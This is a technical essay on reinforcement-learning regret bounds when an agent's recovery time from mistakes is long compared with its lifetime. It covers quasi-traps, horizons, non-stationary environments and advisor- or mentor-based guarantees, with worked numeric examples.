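The amount of training this requires follows from the earlier estimate for UCRL2, in which the next visit to a state-action pair after N visits adds about D√(S/N) to the regret. If training spreads M steps evenly over all SA pairs, the agent starts deployment with an expected loss of about DS√(A/M) per step. For the ten-button machine, this falls below 1 when M reaches 10⁷ and below 0.1 when M reaches 10⁹. A simulator running at 100,000 steps per second would complete 10⁹ steps in less than three hours, and the bound would then be informative from the first real step.

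*Bellman Residual Bracketing* proves that an agent can achieve the best possible diameter-based rate without knowing D in advance, by estimating the environment from samples and then planning with the estimate. The result requires no minimum number of samples.

Standard worst-case bounds do not account for any of this, because they assume that the agent starts out knowing only S and A. Laidlaw and colleagues initialized PPO in 82 of their games with policies trained on human play or on similar games. Three of the five bounds they compared did not depend on the starting policy, so those bounds could not reflect its effect.

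To use the formulas after training, the operator should count only what the agent still has to find out. If training has ruled out eight of the ten buttons in every state, A is 2. If training has made the operator of a two-button machine 99% sure which button is harmless, the expected loss from the first press falls from 500 steps to 10. An agent that stops learning once deployed has no threshold time, because its average loss per step stays the same for as long as it runs.

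All of this depends on the simulator being accurate, and the slower the recovery, the more accurate it must be. As with UCRL2's own estimates, an error of one percentage point in a transition probability can reduce reward by up to 0.01 × D per step. Keeping that loss below 0.1 requires the probability to be right to within a tenth of a percentage point when D is 100 steps, and to within one in ten million when D is a million steps. Longer training in the same simulator would not reveal such an error, since the simulator would repeat it every time.

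## Whether recovery slower than the lifetime amounts to a trap

Suppose a broken machine takes ten years on average to repair, and its operator has a one-year contract. The machine is recoverable and its diameter is finite, so the regret theorems apply to it. But the operator's year would be almost the same if the machine could never be repaired.

Vanessa Kosoy coined the word quasi-trap for mistakes like breaking this machine. The idea dates from 2019 or soon after, since Kosoy's example of a modern learning system was AlphaStar, which DeepMind unveiled that year. Kosoy was dissatisfied with regret bounds because each contains some measure of how bad a mistake can be, such as the diameter or the bias span, so the worst possible mistake determines the whole guarantee even if an agent could easily avoid it. Kosoy proposed treating quasi-traps as cautiously as traps, hoping for much stronger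 bounds. Kosoy gave no theorem, but it's easy to prove that quasi-traps and traps are nearly equivalent in a short lifetime.

### The same trap with and without an exit

For any environment with a trap, we can build a copy with an exit, where the agent escapes the trap with probability 1/D on each step it spends there, whatever it does. D is the average number of steps to escape, which equals the diameter if no other journey takes longer on average. We then run the same agent in both environments, using the same random draws for everything except the escape.

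1. Until the first escape, the agent sees the same states and rewards in both environments, so it takes the same actions.
2. The agent spends at most T steps in the trap, and each one brings a 1/D chance of escape. The probability of any escape during the lifetime is therefore at most T/D.
3. If the agent escapes on step t, the two runs can differ only over the remaining T − t steps, by at most 1 per step. Adding this up over all possible escape times, the expected rewards differ by at most T²/(2D).

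With a lifetime of 10,000 steps and an escape time of a million steps, the agent escapes in at most 1% of runs, and having an exit changes its expected reward by at most 50 out of 10,000.

Knowing whether the exit exists would barely help the agent. The best policy for one environment earns almost as much in the other, so the highest achievable rewards in the two environments differ by at most 50.

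An agent can't learn by waiting whether it is stuck permanently. If it has been stuck for n steps, it can be about 95% confident that the average escape time is more than n/3, because with a shorter one it would probably have escaped already. At that confidence, an agent stuck for all 10,000 steps of its lifetime can rule out average escape times below about 3,300. But its experience would be almost equally likely if escape took a million steps on average, took a billion, or were impossible.

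Impossibility results for traps also carry over to slow recovery. When a wrong first choice is permanent and the agent has to guess, no algorithm can get expected regret below T/2, which is 5,000 in this example. With the exit, the minimum falls only to 4,975. So a regret bound that covers every environment with a finite diameter cannot guarantee much when D is far above T, whatever the algorithm or proof.

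The comparison above uses reward because regret can be misleading when D is far above T. Regret compares the agent with the best average reward over an endless run, which may depend on events long after the agent has stopped. Suppose a machine breaks with probability 1/D per step, whatever the operator does. If a repair takes D steps on average, the machine works half the time in the long run. If repair is impossible, the long-run average reward is zero. Over a lifetime of D/100 steps, an operator who starts with a working machine collects about 99.5% of the maximum reward in either case. Yet the regret is about −0.5T if repair is possible and about −T if it isn't.

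### Two doors and a slow way out

Plaut and colleagues call the problem of the irreparable first choice "Heaven or Hell". An action the agent hasn't tried might lead to paradise or disaster, so it is risky either to ignore the action or to try it.

We can turn Hell into a quasi-trap by adding an exit to Heaven that opens with probability 1/D on each step. Suppose Heaven pays 1 per step, Hell pays 0, and the agent picks one of two doors at random. If it picks the wrong one, the probability that it is still in Hell after t steps is about e^(−t/D). Adding this up over the lifetime gives D(1 − e^(−T/D)) expected steps in Hell. The agent picks the wrong door half the time, so the expected share of its lifetime that it loses is

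½ · (D/T) · (1 − e^(−T/D)).

| Average time to escape | Expected share of lifetime lost | Chance of never escaping after the wrong door |
|---|---|---|
| T/100 | 0.005 | Practically zero |
| T/10 | 0.05 | 0.005% |
| T | 0.32 | 37% |
| 10T | 0.48 | 90% |
| 100T | 0.498 | 99% |
| Infinite (a true trap) | 0.50 | 100% |

Hell gradually becomes more like a trap as the escape time D grows relative to the agent's lifetime T. The expected loss is 10% of a true trap's when D is T/10, 50% when D is about 0.63T, and 90% when D is about 4.7T. For an agent that runs for a year, most of the change therefore happens between escape times of about five weeks and nearly five years.

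Individual agents fare very differently from the average. When D equals T, 37% of the agents that choose the wrong door spend their whole lifetime in Hell. The rest get out after an average of 42% of their lifetime.

The change is gradual partly because the exit time is random. If the exit always opened after exactly D steps, the loss would rise in proportion to D and reach 0.50, the same as for a permanent trap, when D equals the lifetime T.

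These losses are also the most reward an agent should give up to find out which door is which, whether by running a test or asking a mentor. A reliable answer is worth up to 5% of the lifetime's reward when D is T/10 and up to 48% when D is 10T, which is almost as much as if Hell were permanent. An agent deciding how careful to be can therefore treat an escape time of ten lifetimes as infinite without much error.

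### One mistake or a hundred

In the two-door problem, the agent makes at most one mistake. An agent that learns by trying everything may make many, and it can run out of time even when D is far below T. Trying every state-action pair can take DSA steps, which is longer than the lifetime if D is above T/(SA). The rule of thumb that the lifetime must exceed D²SA is violated at an even smaller diameter, once D is above √(T/(SA)).

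The table gives the values for the ten-button machine, which has 100 state-action pairs, over a lifetime of 10⁸ steps, or about three years. The last column is the expected share of the lifetime lost to one mistake at the start, assuming the agent earns no reward during recovery.

| D in steps | D in clock time | What fails above this value | Lost to one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(T/(SA)) = 1,000 | 17 minutes | The D²SA rule | 0.001% |
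| T/(SA) = 10⁶ | 12 days | Trying everything, if every trial can cost D | 1% |
| T = 10⁸ | 3 years | Recovering from a single mistake in time | 63% |

A three-year lifetime is too short for the squared rule once recovery takes 17 minutes, but a 17-minute delay in three years would not normally be called a trap. The 17-minute threshold comes from a loose regret bound. A bound with the better rate of √(DSAT) remains informative until D reaches 12 days.

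The 12-day threshold has more to do with the environment itself. If 50 of the 100 pairs are harmful and each loses the operator 12 days, trying them all takes up half the lifetime. No single mistake resembles a trap, but the combined loss is as large as that from a wrong door in the two-door problem with an escape time of 0.63T.

An environment can be too slow to learn even if it has few harmful pairs and any one mistake delays the agent for only a small part of its lifetime. In the maze that Zamir and colleagues used for their lower bound, nothing breaks, and the agent loses its time searching for the one useful button. With their constant, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below a quarter once D can reach 32T/(SA). This threshold is about a year for 100 pairs and under four days for 10,000 pairs, and a four-day delay is only about 0.3% of the lifetime.

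A vacuous bound is poor evidence of a trap, because the time an agent needs to learn the whole environment depends on S and A as well as D. Comparing D with T shows how much of the agent's lifetime one mistake can take up, regardless of the environment's size.

### Journeys that nobody needs to make

The argument about the exit concerns the time needed to escape a bad state, but the diameter may instead be the time needed to reach a bad state from a good one.

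Bartlett and Tewari define a one-way diameter that leaves out such trips. It is the average time the best policy needs to reach the highest-value state from the worst starting state. They prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the bias span is at most the one-way diameter, which is at most the diameter. They also prove that either gap can be arbitrarily large.

In their proof, each step spent travelling to the best state reduces long-run total reward by at most g, the best average reward, so the span is at most g times the one-way diameter. Over a long lifetime T, the best policy earns about gT, so starting in a bad state reduces that total by at most a fraction equal to the one-way diameter divided by T. For example, if the best policy earns 0.1 per step, a 1,000-step recovery loses at most about 100 in reward.

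Bartlett and Tewari also describe an environment where the one-way diameter is the square root of the full diameter. One state gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0. Suppose the agent moves from the bad state to the good one with probability 0.01 per step and falls back with probability 0.0001. Reaching the good state takes 100 steps on average and leaving it takes 10,000, so the one-way diameter is 100 and the full diameter is 10,000. The full diameter is ten times as long as a lifetime of 1,000 steps, yet an agent that starts in the bad state loses only about a tenth of that lifetime getting out.

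The queues that Anselmi and colleagues study are a more realistic case. Suppose a processor has room for nine jobs and can run at ten speeds, from zero to nine jobs per second. New jobs arrive at an average rate of one per second when the queue is empty and more slowly as it fills, and jobs expire after waiting one second on average. The model then takes 19 steps per second.

Their formulas imply that an empty queue takes about two billion steps, or three and a half years, to fill, even with the processor switched off. A full queue takes at most about 140 steps, or seven seconds, to empty. The diameter measures the time to fill the queue, but recovering from the worst state only requires emptying it.

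Anselmi and colleagues show that the bias span grows only in proportion to the number of states. For this queue, it is at most 9 when rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Replacing the diameter with a local diameter for each state, as UCRL3 does, doesn't help, because the step from eight jobs to nine is itself extremely slow.

The leading term of their regret bound does not depend on the diameter or the span, but a second term grows at least as fast as D⁴. For this queue, the second term alone keeps the bound above T until the lifetime exceeds 10⁶⁰ steps, so the guarantee is vacuous for any real processor. A full queue empties in seconds, which is the better reason to think the huge diameter is harmless.

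Comparing the diameter D with the agent's lifetime can give a false alarm. A better comparison uses the recovery time from the states the agent might enter, along with the probability of entering them. A crash that would take 20 years to repair is effectively a trap in a one-year deployment, but if the agent has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, the crash adds almost nothing to the expected loss.

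### When a broken machine still pays

An agent can also recover slowly and lose little reward, as with the broken machine that still yields 0.9 per step. In the two-door problem, replacing Hell with a state that yields 0.9 divides every loss in the table by ten. The average loss for an escape time of ten lifetimes is then 4.8% of the lifetime.

The bias span accounts for these rewards, so it can replace D in the comparison with T when recovery is quick compared with the lifetime. When recovery takes longer than the lifetime, the span can be far too large because it includes losses that would occur after the agent has stopped.

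Suppose a fault reduces reward by 0.001 per step and takes 10¹⁰ steps to clear. The span is 0.001 × 10¹⁰, or ten million, which is ten times the most reward an agent can collect in a lifetime of a million steps. But the agent loses at most 0.001 on each of those million steps, so the fault reduces its total reward by at most 1,000, or 0.1% of the maximum.

A better measure is the difference between the most reward an agent can collect in T steps from the good state and the most it can collect in T steps from the bad one. Bartlett and Tewari use this quantity in their proof, where the span is its limit as T grows. For a fault that reduces reward by a per step and clears with probability 1/D, the difference is

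a · D · (1 − e^(−T/D)).

The loss is about aD, the span, when D is far below T, and about aT, the loss from a permanent fault, when D is far above T. A quasi-trap therefore comes close to a serious trap only if recovery is slow compared with T and a is large. These two conditions match the definition of a trap, which must be both irreversible and harmful.

### An agent that does not know the way out

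So far the agent has escaped at the same rate whatever it does. Usually escape requires particular actions. The diameter D is the travel time of the best policy, which already takes those actions, so an agent that is still learning them may need much longer.

Suppose Hell has ten conditions and ten buttons, and the exit opens only if the agent presses one particular button in one particular condition. Each such press works with probability 1/D. Ignoring the time to move between conditions, an expert needs D presses on average. A novice doesn't know which of the 100 combinations is right, so it has to spread its presses over all of them and needs about 100 × D. With T = 10⁸ and D = 10⁶, an expert who chose the wrong door would lose 1% of the lifetime on average. A novice would lose 63%, because its average time to escape equals the whole lifetime. This happens at D = T/(SA), the same value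 at which trying everything outside the trap takes too long.

How the agent explores also matters. Suppose the exit is a combination lock with eight stages. At each stage, one of ten buttons leads to the next stage and the other nine send the agent back to the start. An expert gets out in eight steps. An agent that can see which stage it is at and remembers what each button did there needs at most 332 steps. An agent that presses buttons at random needs about 111 million on average. Over a lifetime of 10⁸ steps, the random agent would lose about two-thirds of its reward because it is stuck behind the lock.

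A small diameter D therefore doesn't prove that an agent will recover in time, because the agent may not find the fast route. A very long escape time does rule out quick recovery, even for an agent that already knows the environment. But a D larger than T is a false alarm if the slow journey doesn't matter.

### Counting an action as irreversible after K steps

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) counts an action as reversible only if the agent returns within K steps to the state it just left.

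After each action, the method stores the state and sets a deadline K steps ahead. It records a 1 if the agent returns to that state before the deadline and a 0 if it doesn't. The running average for each state-action pair estimates the probability of returning in time, and the method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward when that estimate is low. A larger K gives the agent more time to return before the method treats an action as irreversible.

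If an action leads to a state from which the agent returns with probability 1/D per step, the estimate settles at about 1 − e^(−K/D). With K = 100, the estimate is nearly 100% for a mean recovery time D of 10 steps, 63% for 100 steps and 1% for 10,000 steps. The deadline K has the same role as the lifetime T in the two-door problem, and the change from reversible to irreversible is just as gradual.

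A deadline much shorter than the lifetime is too strict a test for traps. In a lifetime of 10⁸ steps, an agent that takes 10,000 steps to recover loses only 0.01% of its reward, but with a deadline of K = 100 steps the method would treat the action as almost irreversible. Setting K equal to the lifetime T would remove the mismatch, but then no deadline would pass before the end of the agent's life, so the agent would record every successful return but no failures.

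Returning to the same state is also different from recovering. In "Heaven or Hell", neither door leads back to the starting point, so the method would give both a score of zero and penalise Heaven as heavily as Hell. The score also depends on what the agent does. An agent pressing random buttons in front of the combination lock would rate it as irreversible, while one that had learned the code would not.

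In CliffWalking, a small grid game where a wrong step sends the agent over a cliff, Sorstkins and colleagues report more than 99.8% fewer falls and a 55% higher average return. But their method also includes a rollback, which returns the agent to its previous state when an action is much worse than expected. Their tests of the separate components showed that the rollback was critical to these gains. An agent that can undo its last step can't get trapped, so the results are weak evidence for the K-step score in a deployment without rollback.

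### What a longer life changes

A longer lifetime eventually makes slow recovery tolerable, but it never helps with a trap. With an average escape time of 10⁸ steps, the expected loss in the two-door problem falls as the lifetime grows.

| Lifetime in steps | Share lost with the exit | Share lost in a true trap |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | 48% | 50% |
| 10⁸ | 32% | 50% |
| 10⁹ | 5% | 50% |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.5% | 50% |

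The agent's expected loss with the exit never exceeds D/2, or 50 million steps, however long it runs, whereas without the exit the loss keeps growing in proportion to T.

The regret theorems hold D fixed and let T grow, so this difference makes sublinear regret possible in one environment and impossible in the other. But for an agent that will stop after 10⁷ steps, the exit reduces the expected loss by only about 2.4 percentage points, even though a longer-lived agent would recover.

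The objection is stronger when someone can choose to extend the agent's life, or when its mistakes outlast it. The operator with the one-year contract will probably hand over a broken machine. Because a repair is equally likely on every step, the next operator will still wait ten years on average. If the machine can't be repaired, no later operator will get it working.

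## Which horizon the recovery time should be compared with

Whether recovery is too slow depends on the horizon it is compared with. A ten-year repair would outlast a one-year contract but take up only a tenth of a hundred-year run. The agent's lifetime T is one possible horizon. A shorter one may be more relevant if the agent cares less about distant rewards or the environment changes before the agent stops, and a longer one may be more relevant if someone else inherits the state the agent leaves behind.

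### Discounted rewards

Many agents maximise discounted reward, weighting a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, as in FOCUS. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Leike (2016) proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that ignoring all rewards after a certain step changes a policy's value by at most the share of the total weight that falls after that step. After the first D steps, that share is γ^D. An agent that loses D steps of full reward and then recovers completely therefore loses a share 1 − γ^D of all value, or about 63% when D = 1/(1 − γ).

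The loss is smaller if recovery has a 1/D chance of happening on each step, because it sometimes comes early, when the weights are largest. The share is then D/(D + 1/(1 − γ) − 1). For γ = 0.99, the two formulas give:

| D in steps | Recovery takes exactly D steps | Recovery takes D steps on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 91% |

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) defines the effective horizon as the smallest number of steps beyond which less than a share ε of the discount weight remains. For a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and ε = 5%, it is 299 steps, or five minutes at one step per second. For an agent with this discount factor, a 17-minute repair is almost as bad as a permanent breakdown, even if the agent will run for three years.

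The same agent can also ignore a real trap if the trap is far enough away. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 0.9 per step, and pulling a lever raises this to 1 for 500 steps and then destroys the machine. With γ = 0.99, the discounted average reward per step is 0.9 if the agent leaves the lever alone and 0.993 if it pulls it, so an agent that knows the consequences pulls the lever. Leike and colleagues point out more generally that where recovery is impossible, even the best discounted policy can have regret proportional to T.

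### A horizon that grows with age

Leike and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the environment is recoverable. Suppose one agent follows the best policy from the start, while another follows the worst possible policy for t − 1 steps and then switches to the best one. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their future values shrinks to zero as t grows.

Under this assumption, regret is provably sublinear for any agent whose expected shortfall in discounted value tends to zero, as long as the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. One such agent uses posterior (Thompson) sampling and draws a new environment after each effective horizon. This result covers environments far more general than MDPs, but it gives no rate, so we can't calculate a threshold time from it.

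An environment can be recoverable under one discount function and not under another. In a weakly communicating environment, the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Leike and colleagues note that every such environment with finitely many states is recoverable if the effective horizon grows without limit. They suggest discount weights of e^(−√t)/√t, which make the horizon grow roughly as √t. The table shows how much of its remaining value an agent loses if recovery takes exactly 100 steps.

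| Age in steps | Fixed γ = 0.99 | Weights e^(−√t)/√t |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 63% | 39% |
| 10⁶ | 63% | 5% |
| 10⁸ | 63% | 0.5% |

Recovery takes 100 steps in every row, but in the last column the agent looks further ahead the longer it runs, so the delay matters less. With a fixed γ, the loss could shrink only if recovery became faster over time, which is a much stronger assumption about the environment.

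The horizon can also grow too quickly. If it grows in proportion to the agent's age, the agent may repeatedly spend a fixed fraction of its horizon exploring. This exploration also takes up a fixed fraction of its age, so regret need not be sublinear.

### Judging the agent from where it stands

Another approach compares the agent only with what it could still achieve. Liu and Su (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, define γ-regret as the sum, over all T steps, of

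(1 − γ)V*(s) − r,

where s is the agent's current state, V*(s) is the most discounted reward that any policy can expect from there, and r is the reward the agent receives. The factor 1 − γ turns the discounted total into an average per step.

The bounds on γ-regret don't contain the diameter. Liu and Su note that later work established the best rate as √(SAT/(1 − γ)), apart from constants and logarithms. This is √(DSAT) with 1/(1 − γ) in place of D. For the ten-button machine with γ = 0.99, this rate falls below T after 10,000 steps, or three hours, even if a repair takes a century. Liu and Su's own bound, with all its constants and a 5% chance of failure, takes about 41,000 years to fall below T.

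Such a guarantee can be informative and still miss the worst mistake. In the two-door problem with no exit, an agent that picks the wrong door loses almost 10⁸ in reward over 10⁸ steps, but its γ-regret is at most 1, because nothing it could do in Hell would earn more.

γ-regret can also miss an opportunity. Suppose the upgrade that doubles the old machine's reward from 0.5 to 1 takes 1,000 attempts on average. With γ = 0.99, continued attempts are worth only 0.09 per step, so an operator who never tries has zero γ-regret and an ordinary regret of T/2. Jaksch and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier measure of the same kind. With γ = 0, an agent that always maximises its immediate reward has no regret, even if it never moves to the states where the best rewards are.

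Raising γ extends the measure's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), but the rate √(SAT/(1 − γ)) is below T only if that horizon is shorter than T/(SA). If the ten-button machine runs for a year, T/(SA) is less than four days.

Liu and Su proposed γ-regret because they thought it unfair to compare a short-lived agent with a policy that runs forever. Leike and colleagues' definition of regret avoids that problem by comparing the agent with the policy that earns the most over the same T steps from the same starting point. Choosing the wrong door still counts as a loss of nearly T. This seems the better measure for an agent with a single lifetime.

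### When the environment changes first

So far the environment has followed the same rules throughout. Suppose instead that it changes abruptly ℓ − 1 times, which divides the lifetime into ℓ stationary periods, and that its diameter never exceeds D. Regret now compares the agent in each period with the best policy for that period. Jaksch and colleagues handle this by restarting UCRL2 at intervals and discarding its data each time. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

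65·ℓ^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·DS√(A log(T/δ)).

This is below T when (T/ℓ)^(1/3) is greater than 65·DS√(A log(T/δ)). Cubing both sides gives the average length that a period must have:

T/ℓ > 65³·D³S³·(A log(T/δ))^(3/2).

For the ten-button machine with ten periods and δ = 0.05, each period must last about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ steps, or 91 billion years. Dropping the constants and logarithms reduces this to 1,000 years, compared with four months for UCRL2 in an unchanging environment.

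The increase comes from the restarts, which are about (T/ℓ)^(2/3) steps apart. If the environment changes once a year, UCRL2 keeps its data for only about 28 hours. UCRL2 needs about D²S²A steps between restarts to learn enough, so the environment has to stay the same for about (D²S²A)^(3/2) steps between changes.

A longer lifetime doesn't help if the changes keep coming at the same rate. The number of periods ℓ then grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound, apart from its logarithmic factor. The bound on average regret per step is therefore about the same for a century of yearly changes as for a decade of them.

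Gajane, Ortner and Auer (2018), in *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrarily Changing Rewards*, improve the bound by having UCRL2 plan from only the last W steps. A short window discards data from the old environment quickly but leaves noisy estimates. Their best window grows with D and S. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is about eight months for yearly changes on the ten-button machine, and the required period shrinks to about D²S²A steps, or four months again. With constants and logarithms included, the required period is about 600,000 years for ten periods. They add that a better restart schedule might give the older method a similar bound.

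Forgetting also makes the agent repeat old mistakes. Suppose a two-button machine takes 28 hours to repair on average. An operator who remembers which button is harmful loses 14 hours on average, and only once. An operator who restarts every 28 hours and forgets everything each time has a broken machine about 45% of the time. Recovery must then be fast compared with the interval between restarts, however long the deployment.

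It would be better to forget only after a real change. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) introduced MASTER, an algorithm designed to detect changes without knowing how often they occur. Wei and Luo claimed optimal regret rates in many settings, but not for MDPs without resets. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) showed that MASTER's regret bound exceeds T for every lifetime up to 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, or 13 million years. MASTER's tests cannot detect any change in a lifetime below 1.24 billion steps, or 39 years.

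The same researchers later found an error in MASTER's proof that they believe nobody can repair. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) offers a replacement that matches a new lower bound if changes are far enough apart and the agent can reach the states where they occur. The replacement looks for changes by acting at random in some episodes. That is reasonable when the environment resets after every episode, but on a machine without resets, each search for a change could cause a breakdown.

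Environments can also drift gradually. In *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL*, Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025) prove a regret rate of √(SA)·Δ^(1/6)·T^(5/6) without resets, where Δ is the total change in rewards and transition probabilities. This rate falls below T when T/Δ exceeds S³A³. For the ten-button machine, this allows one unit of change, such as a reward rising from 0 to 1, every 12 days. The rate does not contain D, so the effect of slow recovery is presumably in the constants it omits.

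### What the agent leaves behind

Regret over T steps excludes any reward lost afterwards, so a mistake on the last step reduces the agent's measured reward by at most 1, even if the repair takes a million steps.

An operator who knows the end date can even benefit from this. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 0.9 per step in normal mode and 1 in a fast mode that has a one-in-10,000 chance per step of breaking it. A repair takes a million steps on average. In a long run, normal mode is far better. But to get the most reward by the end date, the operator should switch to fast mode for the last 1,050 steps or so. This adds about 52 to the expected reward and has a 10% chance of leaving the machine broken. The next operator then loses 90,000 in reward on average, if they stay long enough.

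The first operator's expected regret is about −52, so by this measure they did better than the best long-run policy. Jaksch and colleagues note that such gains are at most of order D, which is a small share of a long lifetime. But the next operator's loss can also be of order D, which may be most of their lifetime if it is much shorter than the first operator's.

### For and against a longer horizon

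These examples support planning beyond the end of the deployment. In the fast-mode example, if the operator plans as though the machine will run for just 18 minutes after the handover, normal mode is best until the real end.

Planning for more steps than the agent has can also lower its total reward. Liu and Su give the example of a poor region and a rich one, separated by N states that each give a reward of −1. Suppose the agent can earn 1 per step in the poor region and 3 in the rich one, and N is 1,000. Crossing is worthwhile only if the agent has more than 2,000 steps. An agent that has 1,500 steps but plans for 10,000 will cross and collect 500, when it could have collected 1,500 by staying.

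Whether exploration is worthwhile also depends on the horizon. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit in which one arm is known to give a reward slightly below 1. Of the n other arms, one gives 1 and the rest give 0. With 1,000 unknown arms and a known arm that gives 0.99, an agent loses about 500 in reward while finding the best arm, and it recovers that loss only after about 50,000 pulls.

A longer horizon can make an agent less careful about quasi-traps. Suppose a machine yields a reward of 0.8 per step, and an experiment is equally likely to raise this to 1 permanently or to break the machine for ten years on average. Over one year, the expected gain is 0.1 years' worth of full reward and the expected loss is 0.38, so the agent should refuse. Over a century, the expected gain is 10 and the expected loss is 4, so the agent should accept. People who will be there for the next ten years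 but won't share in the later gains have good reason to object.

The agent also needs to know which horizon it is planning for. Kosoy distinguishes between using one policy for all horizons and choosing a policy for a known horizon t. If a single policy has a fixed probability p of entering a trap, its regret grows at least linearly, on the order of p·t. A policy chosen for a known horizon can be more cautious when t is larger, so that p shrinks and the regret is sublinear. Kosoy's agent does this by letting an advisor act for it on about t^(2/3) steps.

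Suppose that this reduces the probability of entering a trap to t^(−1/3). An agent prepared for a million steps has a 1% chance of entering one. If its owner extends its life to a billion steps, the expected loss is up to ten million, ten times as much as for an agent prepared for a billion steps from the start. But the second agent relies on its advisor for about a million steps. If it does this at the beginning and its owner stops it after a million steps, it will never have acted on its own.

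It therefore seems better to keep T as the horizon for the agent's own rewards and add a separate penalty for the state it leaves behind. The penalty would be the reward the next operator can expect to lose, over their whole stay, by starting in that state instead of a good one. In the fast-mode example, if the next operator stays for many millions of steps, each step in fast mode gains 0.1 but adds about 90 to the expected penalty, so the first operator would never use fast mode.

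## Guarantees that remain informative in a short lifetime

If an agent's lifetime T is short enough, no algorithm can guarantee good performance in every environment of a given size and diameter. Knowing an upper bound on the bias span reduces the lifetime needed for an informative guarantee, and narrower guarantees can reduce it further. These may assume that the agent can consult an expert or knows some actions are harmless, or they may measure it against an easier target than the best long-run policy. Each replaces the diameter D with another quantity, which can be just as large.

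### An advisor who avoids traps

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let an advisor act at any step and observe what the advisor does. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behavior, and one of them must be true. Kosoy assumes that the advisor is "sane", meaning that the advisor never takes an action that reduces long-run value and, in every state, takes a long-run optimal action with probability above ε. A sane advisor can still perform poorly. For example, no pull in a multi-armed bandit reduces long-run value, so even an advisor who pulls arms at random is sane if ε is small enough.

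The agent works in intervals:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random, favouring the likelier ones, and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still holds. If the advisor might take the action under every one of them, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise it delegates the step.
4. After each step it updates its beliefs, and it discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cutoff. Without the cutoff, one far-fetched hypothesis could keep the agent asking for a very long time.

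Regret here compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment, traps included. Kosoy discounts rewards by a factor γ and scales the total so that its maximum is 1. The regret is then at most a constant times

(N⁶ · log N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) · (1 − γ))^(1/4).

The quantity t replaces the diameter D. It is roughly the reward lost to the worst mistake that isn't fatal, averaged over the hypotheses, so a permanent trap adds nothing to it.

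We can treat 1/(1 − γ) as the lifetime and ignore the constant. For the ten-button machine with t = 100, ε = 0.1 and two hypotheses, the bound becomes informative after about 90,000 steps, or 25 hours. With ten hypotheses, it takes about 150 years. Most of that increase comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for every hypothesis. If the operator accepts a guarantee that holds on average over the ten, N² replaces N⁶ and the time falls to about five days.

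Because of the fourth root, limiting the loss to 0.1 takes 10,000 times as long as the threshold, or 28 years with two hypotheses. The agent delegates to the advisor only a few thousand times over those 28 years, since the number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). That is far fewer than in Kosoy's scheme for a known horizon, where the number grows as t^(2/3). The agent must know γ in advance.

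This guarantee still depends on recovery time, through t. Breaking a machine that takes ten years to repair loses no value in the long-run limit, so an advisor can break it and still count as sane. With t at ten years, the wait for two hypotheses is about 8,900 years. One remedy is to write the hypotheses as if the repair never happens. Over a one-year lifetime, the earlier argument about exits limits the resulting error in expected reward to 5%, and t falls back to 100. But to count as sane, the advisor must then never break the machine, which is more than Kosoy's theorem requires.

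### Asking about unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues need no list of hypotheses, and their agent may never see the same state twice. They describe each state by n numbers and assume that the mentor's action in one state works almost as well in a nearby one, with a shortfall of at most L times the distance. They call this local generalization. The agent never observes its reward. On each step it does the following:

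1. A prediction algorithm guesses what the mentor would do.
2. The agent looks for the nearest state in which the mentor, when asked, took that same action. If the nearest one is more than T^(−1/(n+1)) away, the situation is unfamiliar, so the agent asks and copies the mentor.
3. If the situation is familiar, the agent follows the guess. On a random fraction T^(−1/(2n+2)) of these steps it also asks, to train the predictor.

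Plaut and colleagues first turn a predictor that sees every answer into one that learns from occasional questions. They then add the familiarity check, which gives an agent whose total excess risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, shrinks to zero as T grows. Finally, they show that regret is at most about T times that total excess risk, in effect treating every departure from the mentor's behaviour as if it could ruin the whole lifetime. The bound therefore contains no recovery time and applies equally to a ten-minute repair, a ten-year repair and a true trap.

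Their Theorem 10 gives a regret of order

L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ),

where d measures the complexity of the set of policies the mentor might be following, and σ is smaller if the next state can be concentrated on a few possibilities. Dividing by T gives an average regret that falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The number of questions grows with the same power of T as the regret, so by the time the average loss is 0.1, the agent is asking on about one step in ten. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

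| Numbers describing a state (n) | Steps for an average loss of 0.1 | At one step per second | Questions to the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 3 hours | 10³ |
| 3 | 10⁸ | 3 years | 10⁷ |
| 6 | 10¹⁴ | 3 million years | 10¹³ |
| 10 | 10²² | 3 × 10¹⁴ years | 10²¹ |

A robot arm with six joints needs at least six numbers, so this guarantee holds in environments with traps but is still vacuous for any real robot arm. Even the first row is optimistic because it omits the logarithm. With L and d both equal to 1 and no σ term, including it raises 10⁴ steps to about 2 × 10⁹, or 67 years.

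The dimension n, not the traps, seems to cause the slow rate. Plaut and colleagues point out that an earlier bound by Ortner and Ryabko, for infinite environments in which every mistake is recoverable, has the same exponent. They expect an initial set of recorded examples would help a lot, because the agent would no longer need to cover the whole space with questions.

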